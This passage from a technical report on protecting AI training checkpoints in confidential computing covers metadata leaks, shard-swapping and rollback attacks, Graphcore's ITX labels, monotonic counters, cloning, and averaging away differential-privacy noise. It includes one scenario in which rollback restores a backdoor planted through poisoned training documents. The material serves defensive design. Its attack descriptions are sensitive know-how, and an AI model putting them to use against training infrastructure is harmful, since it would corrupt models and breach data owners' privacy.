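Tensorizer, a similar tool from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts weights in chunks for fast loading. Zhu and colleagues criticise its custom format and limited key management.

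### What encryption leaves visible

AES-GCM ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so encryption doesn't hide the size of a checkpoint. An attacker who sees 840 billion bytes per checkpoint and guesses 12 bytes per weight would estimate that the model has 70 billion weights. The 64 files of equal size suggest that the job runs on 64 GPUs. The timing of the writes shows how long the run has lasted, and the attacker can combine this with the number of GPUs to get a fair estimate of the computing power used. A sudden burst of reads means the job has crashed and is restarting.

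File paths can also reveal information, because training programs often put the step number and project name in them. The CryptoTensors header shows the name and shape of every tensor, which is enough for anyone to work out the number of layers, their width and much of the rest of the architecture. This hardly matters for a published design, but a company may consider a new architecture a trade secret.

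Compression adds another leak, because it makes the size of the encrypted file depend on the contents. It has to come before encryption, since ciphertext looks random and doesn't compress. In *Optimizing Checkpoints with Built-in Memory Page Compression*, Stoyanov (2025) proposed compressing memory pages inside CRIU just before it writes them, partly to make encrypted checkpoints more efficient. The saving may well be worth the leak, since the total size reveals little about individual weights. Sizes for each page or chunk would reveal more, such as which parts of the optimizer state are still mostly zeros.

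A job can easily hide some of this information by using random file names and encrypting the manifest and headers as well as the data. Padding every shard to a round size hides small differences, but disguising a 70-billion-weight model as one twice as large would double the storage. With disk encryption, the host sees only numbered sectors and no file names, but it can still see how much data arrives and when.

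## Preventing the wrong checkpoint from being loaded

An authentication tag proves that a chunk is authentic, but not that it is the one a GPU needs. In the running example, each save leaves about 200,000 authentic chunks on storage the attacker controls, and the attacker can answer a request for one chunk with any of the others. Here, a wrong checkpoint is one in which every byte is authentic but some bytes belong to another job, step, device or position.

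### Authentic data in the wrong place

The simplest attack is a swap between devices. GPU 17 and GPU 18 write shards with the same tensors in the same order, because training programs usually cut each large tensor into equal slices. If the attacker exchanges the two file names, each GPU loads the other's slices, and no error occurs because the shapes match. Some other loading mistakes are detected. *Universal Checkpointing* (2024) reports that ordinary distributed checkpoints cause errors about mismatched names and shapes when a job resumes with a different number of GPUs. Swapped weights would produce a sudden jump in the training loss, the measure of the model's error. Swapped variance values would be harder to spot, because they make later updates the wrong size without changing the model's outputs at first.

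The attacker can also mix shards from different training steps, for example by returning 63 from noon and one from 11:30. One 64th of the state is then half an hour behind the rest, and training probably continues with slight damage. A crash halfway through a save can leave the same mixture on disk without any attacker. A single shard can also mix steps if training changes some of the weights while they are being copied out of GPU memory. *Check-N-Run* (2020), a checkpointing system for recommendation models, prevents this by pausing training during the copy.

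Another job's checkpoint may have the same file layout as the correct one, because companies often train several versions of one model on different data. If the jobs share a key, the attacker can substitute a complete checkpoint from a failed experiment, and every tag will verify.

Finally, the attacker can leave the weights alone and replace only the small record of the job's position in the training data.

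### Graphcore's labels

Microsoft Research and Graphcore, a British company that calls its AI chips intelligence processing units (IPUs), designed a checkpoint format that deals with most of these attacks. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) describes IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), a set of experimental security features in Graphcore's GC200 chip. The GC200 has 1,472 small cores, called tiles, each with its own memory, for a total of about 900 MB.

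Unlike NVIDIA's confidential mode, ITX can protect a job without a confidential virtual machine. Encryption engines on the IPU sit between its tiles and the PCIe bus, and a separate security chip on the board, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), loads keys into them. The engines encrypt a checkpoint before it leaves the IPU, so the host can store it without ever having a key.

Data travels in frames of at most 1 KB. A frame starts with a 16-byte nonce, followed by the ciphertext and a 16-byte tag. The engines use AES-GCM but always leave the associated data empty, so the designers put the label that identifies each frame in the nonce. The nonce of a checkpoint frame has six fields:

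| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint type | Checkpoint data, as opposed to training data or program code |
| Restart number | How many times the job has resumed |
| Checkpoint identifier | Which save the frame belongs to |
| IPU | Which chip wrote the frame |
| Tile | Which core on that chip wrote it |
| Frame index | The frame's place in that tile's part of the checkpoint |

Every frame gets a different combination, which satisfies AES-GCM's rule against repeated nonces. The host can read the label but can't change it, because the tag depends on the nonce.

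The fields fit easily in the nonce. The engine uses 32 of the nonce's 128 bits as a block counter, which leaves 96. The paper doesn't give each field's width, but 11 bits are enough to number 1,472 tiles. A tile's memory of roughly 600 KB fits in fewer than 1,024 frames, so 10 bits are enough for the frame index. That leaves 75 bits for the other four fields.

The CCU also uses a new checkpoint key after every restart. Each party to the job, such as the model's developer or an owner of training data, supplies a secret random number for the run. The CCU combines them with a key derivation function (KDF), which turns secrets into keys:

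k_save = KDF(s₁, s₂, …, "ck").

To resume a job, the parties send the previous run's numbers as well as new ones. The CCU recomputes the old key to load the checkpoint and derives a new key for later saves. The new key differs from the old one as long as at least one party picks a new number, so a restart can't repeat a nonce under an old key.

### How the tiles save and restore

The protocol has four steps:

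1. The CCU puts a restart number and a checkpoint identifier in a fixed place in each tile's memory, along with the start-up program.
2. If the restart number is not empty, the job is resuming. Each tile works out the nonces it expects for its part of that checkpoint and reads the frames.
3. Each tile adds one to its restart number and starts or resumes training.
4. At regular intervals, each tile writes its part of the state, using nonces built from its current values, and then adds one to its checkpoint identifier.

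Every frame in step 2 must pass two checks. The encryption engine first recomputes the tag, using the nonce that arrived with the frame. A matching tag shows that the frame is authentic, but the engine has no record of which frame should arrive. Software on the tile then compares the frame's nonce with the expected one. If they differ, the tile raises a security exception, and the CCU can end the job and wipe the chip's memory. The tile also reads a predetermined number of frames, so the attacker can't pass off a shortened file as a complete one.

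The second check stops the wrong checkpoint from being loaded. A label on a file is useful only if the reader already has a trusted value to compare it with. In ITX, the attestation report includes the restart number and checkpoint identifier, so the parties can check them before they send any keys.

### The attacks, one at a time

Suppose a job is resuming from checkpoint 12 of restart 3, and tile 700 on IPU 0 requests frame 5. The following table is this report's own analysis of the protocol, because Vaswani and colleagues don't work through each substitution.

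| What the attacker supplies instead | What differs | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 5 from tile 701 | Tile field | Nonce comparison |
| Frame 5 from tile 700 on IPU 1 | IPU field | Nonce comparison |
| Frame 6 from the same tile | Frame index | Nonce comparison |
| The same frame from checkpoint 11 | Checkpoint identifier | Nonce comparison |
| The same frame from restart 2 | Key and restart number | Tag check |
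| The same frame from another job | Key | Tag check |
| Any of these with a rewritten nonce | Nonce no longer fits the tag | Tag check |

The nonce has no field identifying the job, so only the key separates one job from another. The key depends on the parties' random numbers and a fixed text. If every party reused its number in a second job with the same layout, a frame from one job could pass both checks in the other. The design calls for new numbers in every run, so this would be a user error, but adding a job field would be a simple safeguard.

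A complete older checkpoint passes every check if the host asks for it and the parties agree. Vaswani and colleagues declare freshness out of scope and note that ensuring it would require some form of trusted persistent storage.

### False data offsets

An ITX checkpoint also records how far the job has read into each stream of training data. It stores these offsets twice, once with the protected state and once in plaintext. The host software has no key, so it uses the plaintext copy to find the right part of the encrypted training data and put it in a buffer for the tiles to read.

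Suppose the true offset is frame 8,000,000 and the attacker changes the plaintext copy to 2,000,000. The host then delivers old training data, and every tag verifies because the data is authentic. However, training data is also labelled with a type, a stream number and a frame index in its nonces, so a tile due to receive frame 8,000,000 rejects frame 2,000,000 and raises an exception. The attack only stops the job, which the attacker could do more easily by switching off the machine.

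This result is an inference from the design, and it holds only if the tile takes its expected position from the protected copy. The paper says that a restored job resumes its streams "from the checkpointed offsets", which is consistent with that, but it doesn't discuss a false plaintext value. An implementation that took the plaintext offset as the expected position would let the attacker choose which documents are used for training again.

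Replacing the protected offset with one from another checkpoint should fail for the same reason as replacing weights, provided the offset is in frames with the same labels. The plaintext copy of the offset reveals how far training has progressed, but the host can already work that out from the data it delivers.

### What the prototype measured

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a development board with one GC200 running at a reduced speed of 900 MHz. They trained three image-recognition networks, ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, which have 20, 56 and 110 layers. The training data was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 50,000 training images. Each network reached the same accuracy with and without protection.

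| Network | Images per second, unprotected | Images per second, protected | Extra time | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% | 34 |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% | 26 |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% | 34 |

The extra seconds come from dividing the number of images in each run by the two speeds. The percentages vary so much because protection added about half a minute to every run, but without it the ResNet-20 run took only about a minute and the ResNet-110 run took 18 minutes. The abstract's figure of less than 5% applies only to the largest network.

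The 2022 paper attributes virtually all of the overhead to programming the encryption engines and only 1.3% to encrypting data. A later version, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023), attributes 40% to initialisation and attestation, 43% to launching the job (including setting up the engines), 13% to shutting it down and 4% to encryption during the run. In both breakdowns, nearly all of the overhead occurs once per run, so it would hardly matter in a job that lasts for weeks.

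These results provide little evidence about large checkpoints. ResNet-110 has fewer than 2 million weights, so its checkpoints take up a few megabytes, and neither version reports how long a save takes. Neither version implements secure resumption, the part that matters most here, so the attack table above describes only the protocol's design. The prototype supported only one IPU, so a swap between chips couldn't be tested either. It also put code, training data and checkpoints in a single key region, which suggests that it didn't use separate checkpoint keys.

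The 2023 version keeps the same nonce fields, still uses a new key for each restart, and condenses the four steps into three. Freshness is still out of scope. Traffic between IPUs is still unencrypted, so someone with physical access could alter data as it moves between chips, and the job would then save the altered data under a correct label.

ITX doesn't seem to have reached customers. Its designers wrote that it needed significant work before production, and Graphcore soon had other problems. Microsoft's 2019 contract to buy its chips fell through, according to Techzine's *After Arm adventure SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*. The cloud company DigitalOcean announced in its *Release Note* (2024) that it had removed IPU machines from its notebook service. SoftBank bought Graphcore later that year and has since invested another $457 million in it, according to Ekonomim's *SoftBank’tan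 dev hamle*. Harold (2026), in *Europe’s AI chip moment*, also describes renewed investment but doesn't mention confidential computing.

### When the number of GPUs changes

IPU and tile numbers work as labels because Graphcore's compiler fixes in advance what each tile holds. A job on a GPU cluster can't rely on a fixed layout. If one of the eight machines in the running example fails and no replacement is available, the owner may prefer to continue on 56 GPUs. Each GPU then needs a larger slice of every tensor than before. A label with only "shard 17 of 64" doesn't match any GPU's place in the new job, so the loader has to either reject the checkpoint or ignore the label, and ignoring it would allow swaps again.

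The label should therefore identify the data itself, for example by tensor, rows and training step. Ordinary checkpointing systems already store most of this information so that a job can resume on a different number of GPUs. *Universal Checkpointing* uses a consolidated copy of each parameter that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) leaves the shards as they are and adds one global metadata file that maps every tensor slice to a range of bytes. When a job loads a checkpoint, each process compares the slices it needs with those in the file and fetches the bytes where they overlap. The system redistributes data loader state in a similar way.

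On hostile storage, a file like this needs as much protection as the weights, because an attacker who could edit it could direct a GPU to the wrong tensor without changing any of the shards. A program that converts a checkpoint to another layout has to decrypt the old chunks and create tags for the new ones, so it must run inside a TEE and check the old labels before it writes new ones.

### A manifest for the running example

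The manifest sketched here combines ITX's labels with the tensor maps of ordinary checkpointing. It is a proposal based on those designs, and its fields would look like this:

| Manifest field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Job | A random 128-bit number from the first start | Loading another job's checkpoint |
| Restart number | 3 | Mixing two attempts at the same step |
| Step | 41,600 | Mixing shards from different steps |
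| Data position | Documents used so far, in a fixed global order | Pairing weights with the wrong data |
| Other small state | Random-number state and learning-rate schedule | Resuming with mismatched settings |
| Shard list | 64 file names, each with the hash of that shard's index | Swapped, altered or missing shards |

One authentication tag or signature covers the whole manifest. Each shard has an index that lists each chunk's hash, tensor name, rows and number format, along with the full shape of its tensor. For instance, GPU 17's index might have an entry for rows 2,176 to 2,303, out of 8,192, of the variance values for one tensor in layer 12. With 8,192 columns and 4 bytes per value, that slice fills exactly one 4 MiB chunk.

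If the manifest lists the hash of each shard's index instead of a hash of the whole shard, a GPU can check one chunk without reading all 12 GB. The 3,128 chunk hashes in each index take about 100 KB, and the manifest stays at a few kilobytes. Each chunk's associated data can repeat the job, restart number, step, tensor and rows. Repeating these values takes no storage, because the loader supplies the ones it expects.

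Two saves can have the same step number. Suppose the job crashes while saving step 41,600, after 40 of the 64 shards have reached the disk. It resumes from step 41,500, reaches step 41,600 again and saves all 64. The storage now also holds 40 leftover shards with the right job, step and position but probably slightly different values, because large GPU jobs rarely repeat their arithmetic exactly. The restart number distinguishes the leftover shards from the new ones, and a new key for each save attempt would also make the leftover shards fail their tag checks. The restart number has to come from a source that the attacker can't reset, since two copies of the job started from the same state would otherwise use the same restart number.

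The job should write the manifest last. Each of the 64 writers sends its restart number, step and index hash to a coordinating process in one of the virtual machines. The coordinator checks that the restart numbers and steps match across all 64, and only then writes the manifest. Shards without a manifest don't count as a checkpoint, so a crash during a save can't leave a mixture that looks complete. These checks don't detect a shard whose contents changed during copying, because the job itself would give the damaged data a valid label. The training program therefore still has to keep the state fixed while copying it, as *Check-N-Run* does.

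The loader must get the expected job number from somewhere other than the manifest, such as the owner's signed configuration or the service that releases the keys. Another job's complete checkpoint includes its own valid manifest, so a loader that took the expected job number from that manifest would accept the wrong checkpoint. When a job is supposed to start from another job's weights, as in fine-tuning, the configuration can name the earlier job and give the hash of the exact manifest to load.

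The data position should be a single global number, because 64 separate positions would be hard to divide among 56 GPUs. A single number is enough if the document order doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. If it does, the manifest also needs each data loader's state and a rule for redistributing it.

### Restoring 64 shards on 56 GPUs

On 56 GPUs, each GPU needs up to 147 of the tensor's 8,192 rows. Counting from 0, GPU 15 needs rows 2,205 to 2,351. The first 99 of those rows are in the chunk that the old GPU 17 wrote, and the other 48 are in the old GPU 18's chunk. The loader finds both entries in the indexes, checks the indexes against the manifest, and fetches the two chunks. It then verifies and decrypts the chunks, keeping only the rows that GPU 15 needs.

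Authentication means the loader has to read both chunks in full instead of fetching just the 147 rows, because a tag can't be checked against part of a chunk. Ordinary checkpoints can have a similar problem. *Orbax* (2026), which describes a checkpointing library for JAX, explains that after a change of layout, the range a GPU needs may not line up with the saved chunks. The library lets users split the data into smaller chunks, but they have to choose the boundaries when they save.

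The amount of extra reading depends on whether the GPUs share chunks. If all 56 GPUs fetch their chunks separately, they read 119 chunks for this tensor instead of 64, or 86% more data. If each virtual machine fetches a chunk once and shares it among its eight GPUs, the total falls to 70 chunks, or 9% more. Chunks of 256 KiB would reduce the extra reading to about 5% even without sharing, but would require 16 times as many tags and hashes. These figures assume that the job splits tensors by rows. If the new layout splits them by columns, every GPU needs a small part of every chunk, so a job that may switch to columns should divide its tensors by both rows and columns when it saves.

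The loader should also check that the slices in the indexes cover every tensor exactly once. A bug during the save could leave a gap, and some of the new job's weights would then keep their random starting values.

The seven remaining virtual machines each read the storage separately, so the attacker can give four of them the manifest for step 41,600 and the other three the manifest for step 41,500. Each machine then finds a valid manifest with matching chunks, but the job has mixed two steps. To prevent this, the machines can exchange the 32-byte hashes of their manifests over their encrypted connections and refuse to start training unless all seven match.

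## Stale checkpoints and duplicate runs

When a job restarts, its virtual machines can compare manifest hashes to detect whether an attacker has given them different checkpoints. This comparison doesn't detect a rollback attack in which every machine receives the same outdated checkpoint. In the earlier example, where Tuesday's checkpoint replaces Friday's, every machine finds the same valid manifest and every chunk in its proper place.

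A checkpoint is fresh if it is the latest one the job committed. Nothing inside the file can prove that. An old checkpoint still passes verification because its tag depends only on the key and the bytes, which haven't changed. Using a new key for each checkpoint doesn't help, because the job stores the encrypted key beside the data and an attacker can restore both together. A date in the manifest doesn't help either, because a restarted job no longer has its earlier state in memory and so has no later date to compare it with.

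Sealing, which encrypts data under a key that only a particular TEE or program can obtain, has the same limit. In *Elephants Do Not Forget*, Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) point out that a TEE can detect whether someone has altered its sealed state, but not whether that state is the most recent or whether another TEE is already running from it. Detecting either problem requires a record that survives a crash and that the attacker can't reset.

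### Why a crash hides a rollback

*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) defines a rollback attack as one that makes a disk return only an initial part of what a program has written. It distinguishes attacks across a restart from online rollbacks, which happen while the program is running. A program can catch an online rollback by keeping a hash of its latest data in protected memory. If the job in the running example rereads its noon manifest at 12:10, it can check the manifest against the hash it still holds in that memory.

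In an offline rollback, the attacker crashes the machine first. The crash wipes the protected memory, so the restarted job has only the information it would have after an ordinary power failure. Checkpoints are especially vulnerable to this attack because a job normally reads them only after a restart.

Chu and colleagues also distinguish two levels of protection. Rollback detection ensures that the job never continues from stale state, but the job may be unable to continue at all. Rollback resistance lets it recover to a state it could have reached after an ordinary crash. If an attacker deletes Friday's checkpoint, detection prevents the job from resuming from Tuesday's. Recovering Friday's takes resistance, which requires another copy of the data stored where the attacker can't delete it.

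Neither level protects work that the job hasn't saved. An attacker who repeatedly crashes the machines just before each save is due can stop the job from making progress without tampering with any files.

### Numbering the saves

The usual way to detect a rollback is a monotonic counter, a number in trusted storage that can only go up. If the counter stands at 41, the next save works like this:

1. The job encrypts and writes its 64 shards.
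2. It puts the number 42 in the manifest, under the manifest's tag.
3. It raises the counter to 42 and writes the manifest.
4. After a restart, the job reads the counter and accepts only a manifest with the same number.

If the counter is on another machine, the job must also check that the reply in step 4 is current, because an attacker who controls the network could replay an old reply of 41. The job therefore sends a random number with its request, and the counter service signs the reply together with that number.

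Step 3 contains two actions, and the machine can crash between them. Suppose the job raises the counter first and crashes before the manifest reaches the disk. The counter is at 42 but the newest manifest has number 41, so the job rejects it after every restart, and the whole run is unusable. The owner could override the check by hand, but *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) notes that the TEE cannot tell this accident from an attack.

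Writing the manifest first causes a different problem. If the job crashes before it increments the counter, manifest 42 is on the disk while the counter is still at 41. If the job then accepts only manifest 41, it resumes from there, trains for another half hour and writes a second manifest numbered 42. Both match once the counter reaches 42, so the attacker can choose between them. If the job instead accepts either 41 or 42 after a crash, the attacker can choose between those two immediately.

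Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, call the two orders "inc-then-store" and "store-then-inc". The first is safe against rollback but can leave a program unable to recover. The second keeps the program recoverable but can allow rollback.

### How Memoir and Ariadne survive a crash

Parno, Lorch and colleagues (2011), in *Memoir*, solved the crash problem by recording which inputs a program has processed instead of how many. Memoir keeps a short summary of the program's whole history in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most computers. When request r_n arrives, the new summary is

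H_n = Hash(H_{n−1} ‖ r_n),

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The host first writes the latest snapshot and the new request to disk. The protected program checks that the snapshot matches the summary in the TPM, advances the summary to H_n, and only then processes the request.

If the machine crashes after the summary advances but before the new snapshot exists, the host supplies the previous snapshot and the request again. The program hashes them together, finds that the result equals H_n, and repeats the work. It rejects any other request because the hash would differ. Repeating the work is harmless as long as the program is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Any random numbers therefore come from a generator whose seed is part of the encrypted state.

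Parno and colleagues backed the design with a machine-checked proof of 5,816 steps. The protection added 76 milliseconds to each request on the hardware of the time.

*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) returned to a plain counter and reduced the wear on it by changing only one bit of permanent memory per update. Ariadne writes the state before it raises the counter, and it fixes the weakness of that order during recovery. In outline, the restarted program saves the state it has accepted under a later number and moves the counter past any competing copy before it does new work, so a second version of number 42 is useless to an attacker. *Recalling a Witness* (2017) gives a machine-checked proof that recovery in Ariadne can't return the program to an earlier state, though recovery from anything but the last backup may fail.

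Memoir is an imperfect fit for large training jobs because its proof doesn't allow for a rerun that gives a different result. The "request" would be the next half hour of training data. A job on 64 GPUs rarely repeats its arithmetic exactly, so rerunning that request would give slightly different weights.

Training jobs can use a simpler method if the trusted storage has room for a hash as well as a number. The job writes the shards and the manifest, then replaces the old number and manifest hash in trusted storage with the new ones in a single step. If the job crashes before that step, the old checkpoint is still current, and if it crashes afterward, the new one is. A second manifest with number 42 has a different hash, so the job rejects it. The only extra rule is that the job must keep the previous checkpoint until the update succeeds.

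Parno and colleagues rejected a similar scheme because it was slow when every request needed an update, and because an attacker could see the size and timing of a result before deciding whether to let the program commit it. These objections matter little for a job that saves every half hour and whose checkpoints are always the same size, but the second does matter for jobs that add random noise to protect privacy, as shown below.

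### Places to keep the counter

SGX, Intel's older trusted-hardware technology, isolates a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. Some SGX processors came with monotonic counters. According to Sommer and colleagues, an SGX counter takes 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wears out within days. *CRISP* (2024) also calls SGX counters impractical and recommends a protected memory block in the flash storage of many small devices, which is faster and lasts much longer.

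TPM counters are slow too. Liu and colleagues report that incrementing one takes about 97 milliseconds and reading it takes 35. Parno and colleagues found that the standard requires TPMs to support only one increment every five seconds, and that a TPM's permanent memory should survive about 100,000 writes. A program writing once a second would reach that limit in less than 28 hours.

These limits rule out TPMs for a busy database but hardly affect checkpoints. If a job saves every half hour, 100,000 writes last 5.7 years, and a 97-millisecond delay is about 0.005% of the time between saves. The bigger problem is that the counter is inside one machine. Training jobs often restart because a machine has failed, and the counter in that machine can't be read.

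Even in a planned move, earlier methods transferred an enclave's memory but left behind its sealed data and counters, as Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues (2018) explain in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State*. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) handles the counters with an offset. The program carries over the old counter's value, say 42, and adds it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero. But the old machine must still be working for the program to read that value.

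Confidential virtual machines have no counter of their own, because SEV-SNP and TDX provide no permanent trusted storage. The host supplies the virtual machine's disks and other devices, so an attacker who controls the host would also control a counter on any of them. Hardware makers could add a trusted counter. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, built state continuity into the trusted firmware of an open processor design, with less than 1.5% overhead. Their system is for cars and small connected devices with a few kilobytes of state, and no equivalent exists for a GPU server.

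For now, the counter has to be on another computer. ROTE keeps counters and Nimble keeps append-only ledgers. Both spread the record over a group of TEEs so that it survives if some of them crash. Liu and colleagues estimate that software counters like these add one or two rounds of communication to each update. Jin and colleagues note that such services need a majority of the group to be running and honest, which is a large assumption if the attacker operates all the machines. *CRISP* adds that the complexity of these services has limited their use.

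| Method | Cost | Main limit for a training job |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counter | 60–250 ms per update | Wears out, and clouds don't offer it |
| TPM | About 97 ms per update | Belongs to one machine |
| Replicated service (ROTE, Nimble) | One or two network rounds per update | Needs an honest majority |
| Disk replication (Rollbaccine) | At most 19% in most tests | Needs a second copy of all the data |

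A small server on the owner's premises is much simpler and probably enough for a single training job. It would receive 48 updates a day of about 40 bytes each, so it doesn't need to be fast. It does need a backup, because losing the server would leave the job unable to verify any checkpoint. ROTE and Nimble handle the harder case where updates are frequent and nobody has a machine they fully trust.

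### Getting the lost data back

A counter can show that Friday's checkpoint is missing but can't restore it. Rollbaccine, which Chu and colleagues built, can do both. It sits below the file system in a confidential virtual machine, so programs need no changes. It intercepts every write to the disk and copies it to a backup machine, then restores any lost data from the backup after a crash.

Programs already mark the few writes that must survive a crash. Rollbaccine waits for the backup to confirm those writes before continuing and copies the rest in the background, because waiting for every write to be copied would be slow.

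Chu and colleagues found that Rollbaccine's overhead was at most 19% on a PostgreSQL database, the HDFS storage system and a simulated web server. A simulated mail server, which forces its data to disk very often, had 71% throughput overhead and 2.7 times the latency. On write-heavy work, Rollbaccine outperformed Nimble by a factor of 208.

The tests didn't include training checkpoints. A job that writes 98 GB per machine and then forces it to disk once or twice looks more like the easy cases than the mail server. Copying the data would use about 55 MB per second of bandwidth per machine, averaged over the half hour, which is modest for a data-centre network. The backup also doubles the storage needed.

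Owners who don't want to run Rollbaccine can occasionally copy a checkpoint to a second storage company. The files are already encrypted and authenticated, so that company can't read them or change them undetected. As long as the two companies are independent, an attacker at the first can't delete the copies.

Companies that run TEE services in production have mostly built their own protection. Chu and colleagues describe how Signal modified a replication protocol for its key-recovery system and Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework uses a Merkle tree. Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's products for confidential or locked-down containers check disks for changes, but like dm-verity, these checks suit fixed software images better than checkpoints.

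### How often to update the counter

If the job incremented a TPM counter for each of its 200,000 chunks, the updates alone would take more than five hours per checkpoint. One update can cover all the chunks because the manifest already links them.

Sommer and colleagues use the same idea in their storage system, which groups many writes into an epoch and synchronises with a trusted counter service once per epoch. Until then, the attacker can still return the system to the last committed epoch. In blocking mode, the system holds back new changes while an update is pending, so a crash loses at most one epoch. In non-blocking mode, it keeps accepting changes, and a crash can lose up to two. Uncommitted data that is lost can't reappear later as if it were current.

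Each checkpoint is a natural epoch for a training job. The GPUs can keep training during the update, as long as the job doesn't start another save before the service has confirmed the last one. If the owner contacted the service only once every four hours, an attacker could discard up to four hours of training in blocking mode and up to eight in non-blocking mode. Eight hours on 64 GPUs is 512 GPU-hours. An update takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to update so rarely.

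### What an attacker gains from a rollback

The most obvious result is wasted computing time. Restoring Tuesday's checkpoint instead of Friday's discards 72 hours of work on 64 GPUs, or 4,608 GPU-hours. An ordinary crash would lose half an hour at most. If the company that rents out the machines charges by the hour, it has a motive to restore an old checkpoint, although customers would probably notice the step count going backwards if they looked.

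Rollback can also undo a correction. Suppose the owner discovers on Wednesday that some training documents were poisoned to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain phrase triggers. The owner removes the documents and repairs the model. Loading Tuesday's checkpoint restores the damaged weights, and if the list of excluded documents is stored with the checkpoint, it also returns the poisoned documents to the training data. Rollback can likewise bring back personal data that somebody has asked the owner to delete. A single restart is enough to do lasting harm, and the training loss may look normal.

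Owners sometimes go back to an earlier state on purpose, and *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a secure and auditable way to do so. To allow this, the freshness check needs a signed exception from the owner.

If a job's random choices differ each time it restarts, an attacker can also run the same stretch of training repeatedly and keep the result they like best. In ordinary training they have little basis for choosing, because they see only encrypted weights, but if the training relies on random noise for privacy, drawing that noise repeatedly can defeat the protection completely.

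### Averaging away privacy noise

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in a data set. For two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, a randomised method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

for every set of possible results R. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that record. Methods usually achieve this by adding random noise. Each result uses up some privacy, and the simplest rule is to add the ε values together. The owner sets a total, the privacy budget, and the system stops answering when it runs out.

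The budget has to survive restarts, so it is part of the saved state, and an attacker can roll it back. Jin and colleagues consider an attacker at the cloud provider who works with the person asking the questions. After the system answers a question and saves the smaller budget, the attacker crashes the system, restores the older file and asks again. The system has no record of the first answer, so it answers again with new noise.

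Suppose the true answer is 1,000 patients and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. An attacker can't tell from one answer whether a certain patient is among them. But if each of n answers has independent noise with standard deviation σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging 100 answers reduces the noise from 20 to 2. Averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.2, and the attacker can then tell 1,000 patients from 1,001.

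The formal guarantee fails just as quickly. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 10, which raises the factor to about 22,000, but the restored file still records the total ε as zero.

Before an answer leaves the TEE, ElephantDP, built by Jin and colleagues, stores it with the reduced privacy budget and records the new state with a trusted service. The service accepts a new state only if its number is exactly one higher than the last state's. If the system crashes after the state is recorded, it can send the stored answer without drawing new noise. Answering a question took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as in an unprotected version, with smaller slowdowns on complex questions.

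*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in this order of events. ElephantDP controls the release of an answer but not the computation. An attacker can start a computation, measure how long it takes, and stop the machine before it saves anything. Because the record hasn't changed, the attacker can repeat this as often as they like. If the running time depends even slightly on the data, repeated measurements reveal more and more about the data.

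Running time alone can reveal whether a record was in the training data. In a test of a method that trains sets of decision trees, with ε = 0.1, a single timing identified the presence of one extra record 29% of the time, with false alarms in 0.2% of cases. The test deliberately exaggerated the effect by training 30,000 trees on just three records, but it shows that the formal guarantee doesn't cover timing.

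MammothDP adapts Memoir to close the gap. At the start, each data owner contributes randomness, and the system derives a seed from their contributions and seals it with the model. Before computing each training round, the system adds the new input to the hash chain and updates the trusted record. If the machine crashes, the system can rerun the round only with the same input and seed.

With a fixed seed, every rerun returns f(D) + z with the same noise z. The average of 100 reruns is therefore still f(D) + z, and the attacker learns nothing from it beyond the first result. The code also has to run in nearly constant time, because even permitted reruns give the attacker more timings to study.

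A seed alone would not be enough, because an attacker could restart with the same seed but different data and get f(D) + z and f(D′) + z. Subtracting one result from the other would remove the noise entirely, whereas averaging only reduces it. MammothDP's hash chain prevents this by tying the rerun to the original input.

For a large model trained with differential privacy, the checkpoint should therefore include the state of the noise generator. The trusted record should also specify the next stretch of training data before the job processes it. Encryption nonces still need a source separate from the noise generator, because they must never repeat.

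### Cloning a job

Cloning means starting two or more live copies of a job from the same saved state. An attacker can load the latest checkpoint into every copy, and each will pass the freshness check, because the counter shows which state is current but not how many jobs are using it.

*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes live cloning, which copies a running program with its memory, from non-live cloning, which copies only the code and the stored state. SGX's memory protection blocks live cloning, but non-live cloning remains possible on the same machine because every enclave running the same program there can obtain the same sealing key.

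A study of 72 published SGX systems found 14, about 20%, vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 had monotonic counters that protected them against rollback. Another seven never stored any state, which ruled out rollback but still allowed an attacker to start two copies and connect different users to each. Databases had the highest rate of vulnerability, with nine of the 14 databases studied open to cloning.

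One of the three systems with counters shows how the protection fails. BI-SGX lets researchers run calculations on other people's encrypted data. It originally had no way to check that the host returned the right item for a given index, so other researchers proposed taking each index from a monotonic counter and sealing it with the data. Briongos and colleagues attack this repaired version by running two copies at once:

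1. The counter is at 10, and each copy receives a different piece of data.
2. The first copy raises the counter to 11. The attacker pauses it.
3. The second copy raises the counter to 12.
4. The attacker lets both continue. Each reads the counter, gets 12, and seals its data under that number.

The host now has two valid items for index 12 and can supply either one. This was possible even though the counter never went backwards, because incrementing and reading it were two separate steps when they should have been a single operation.

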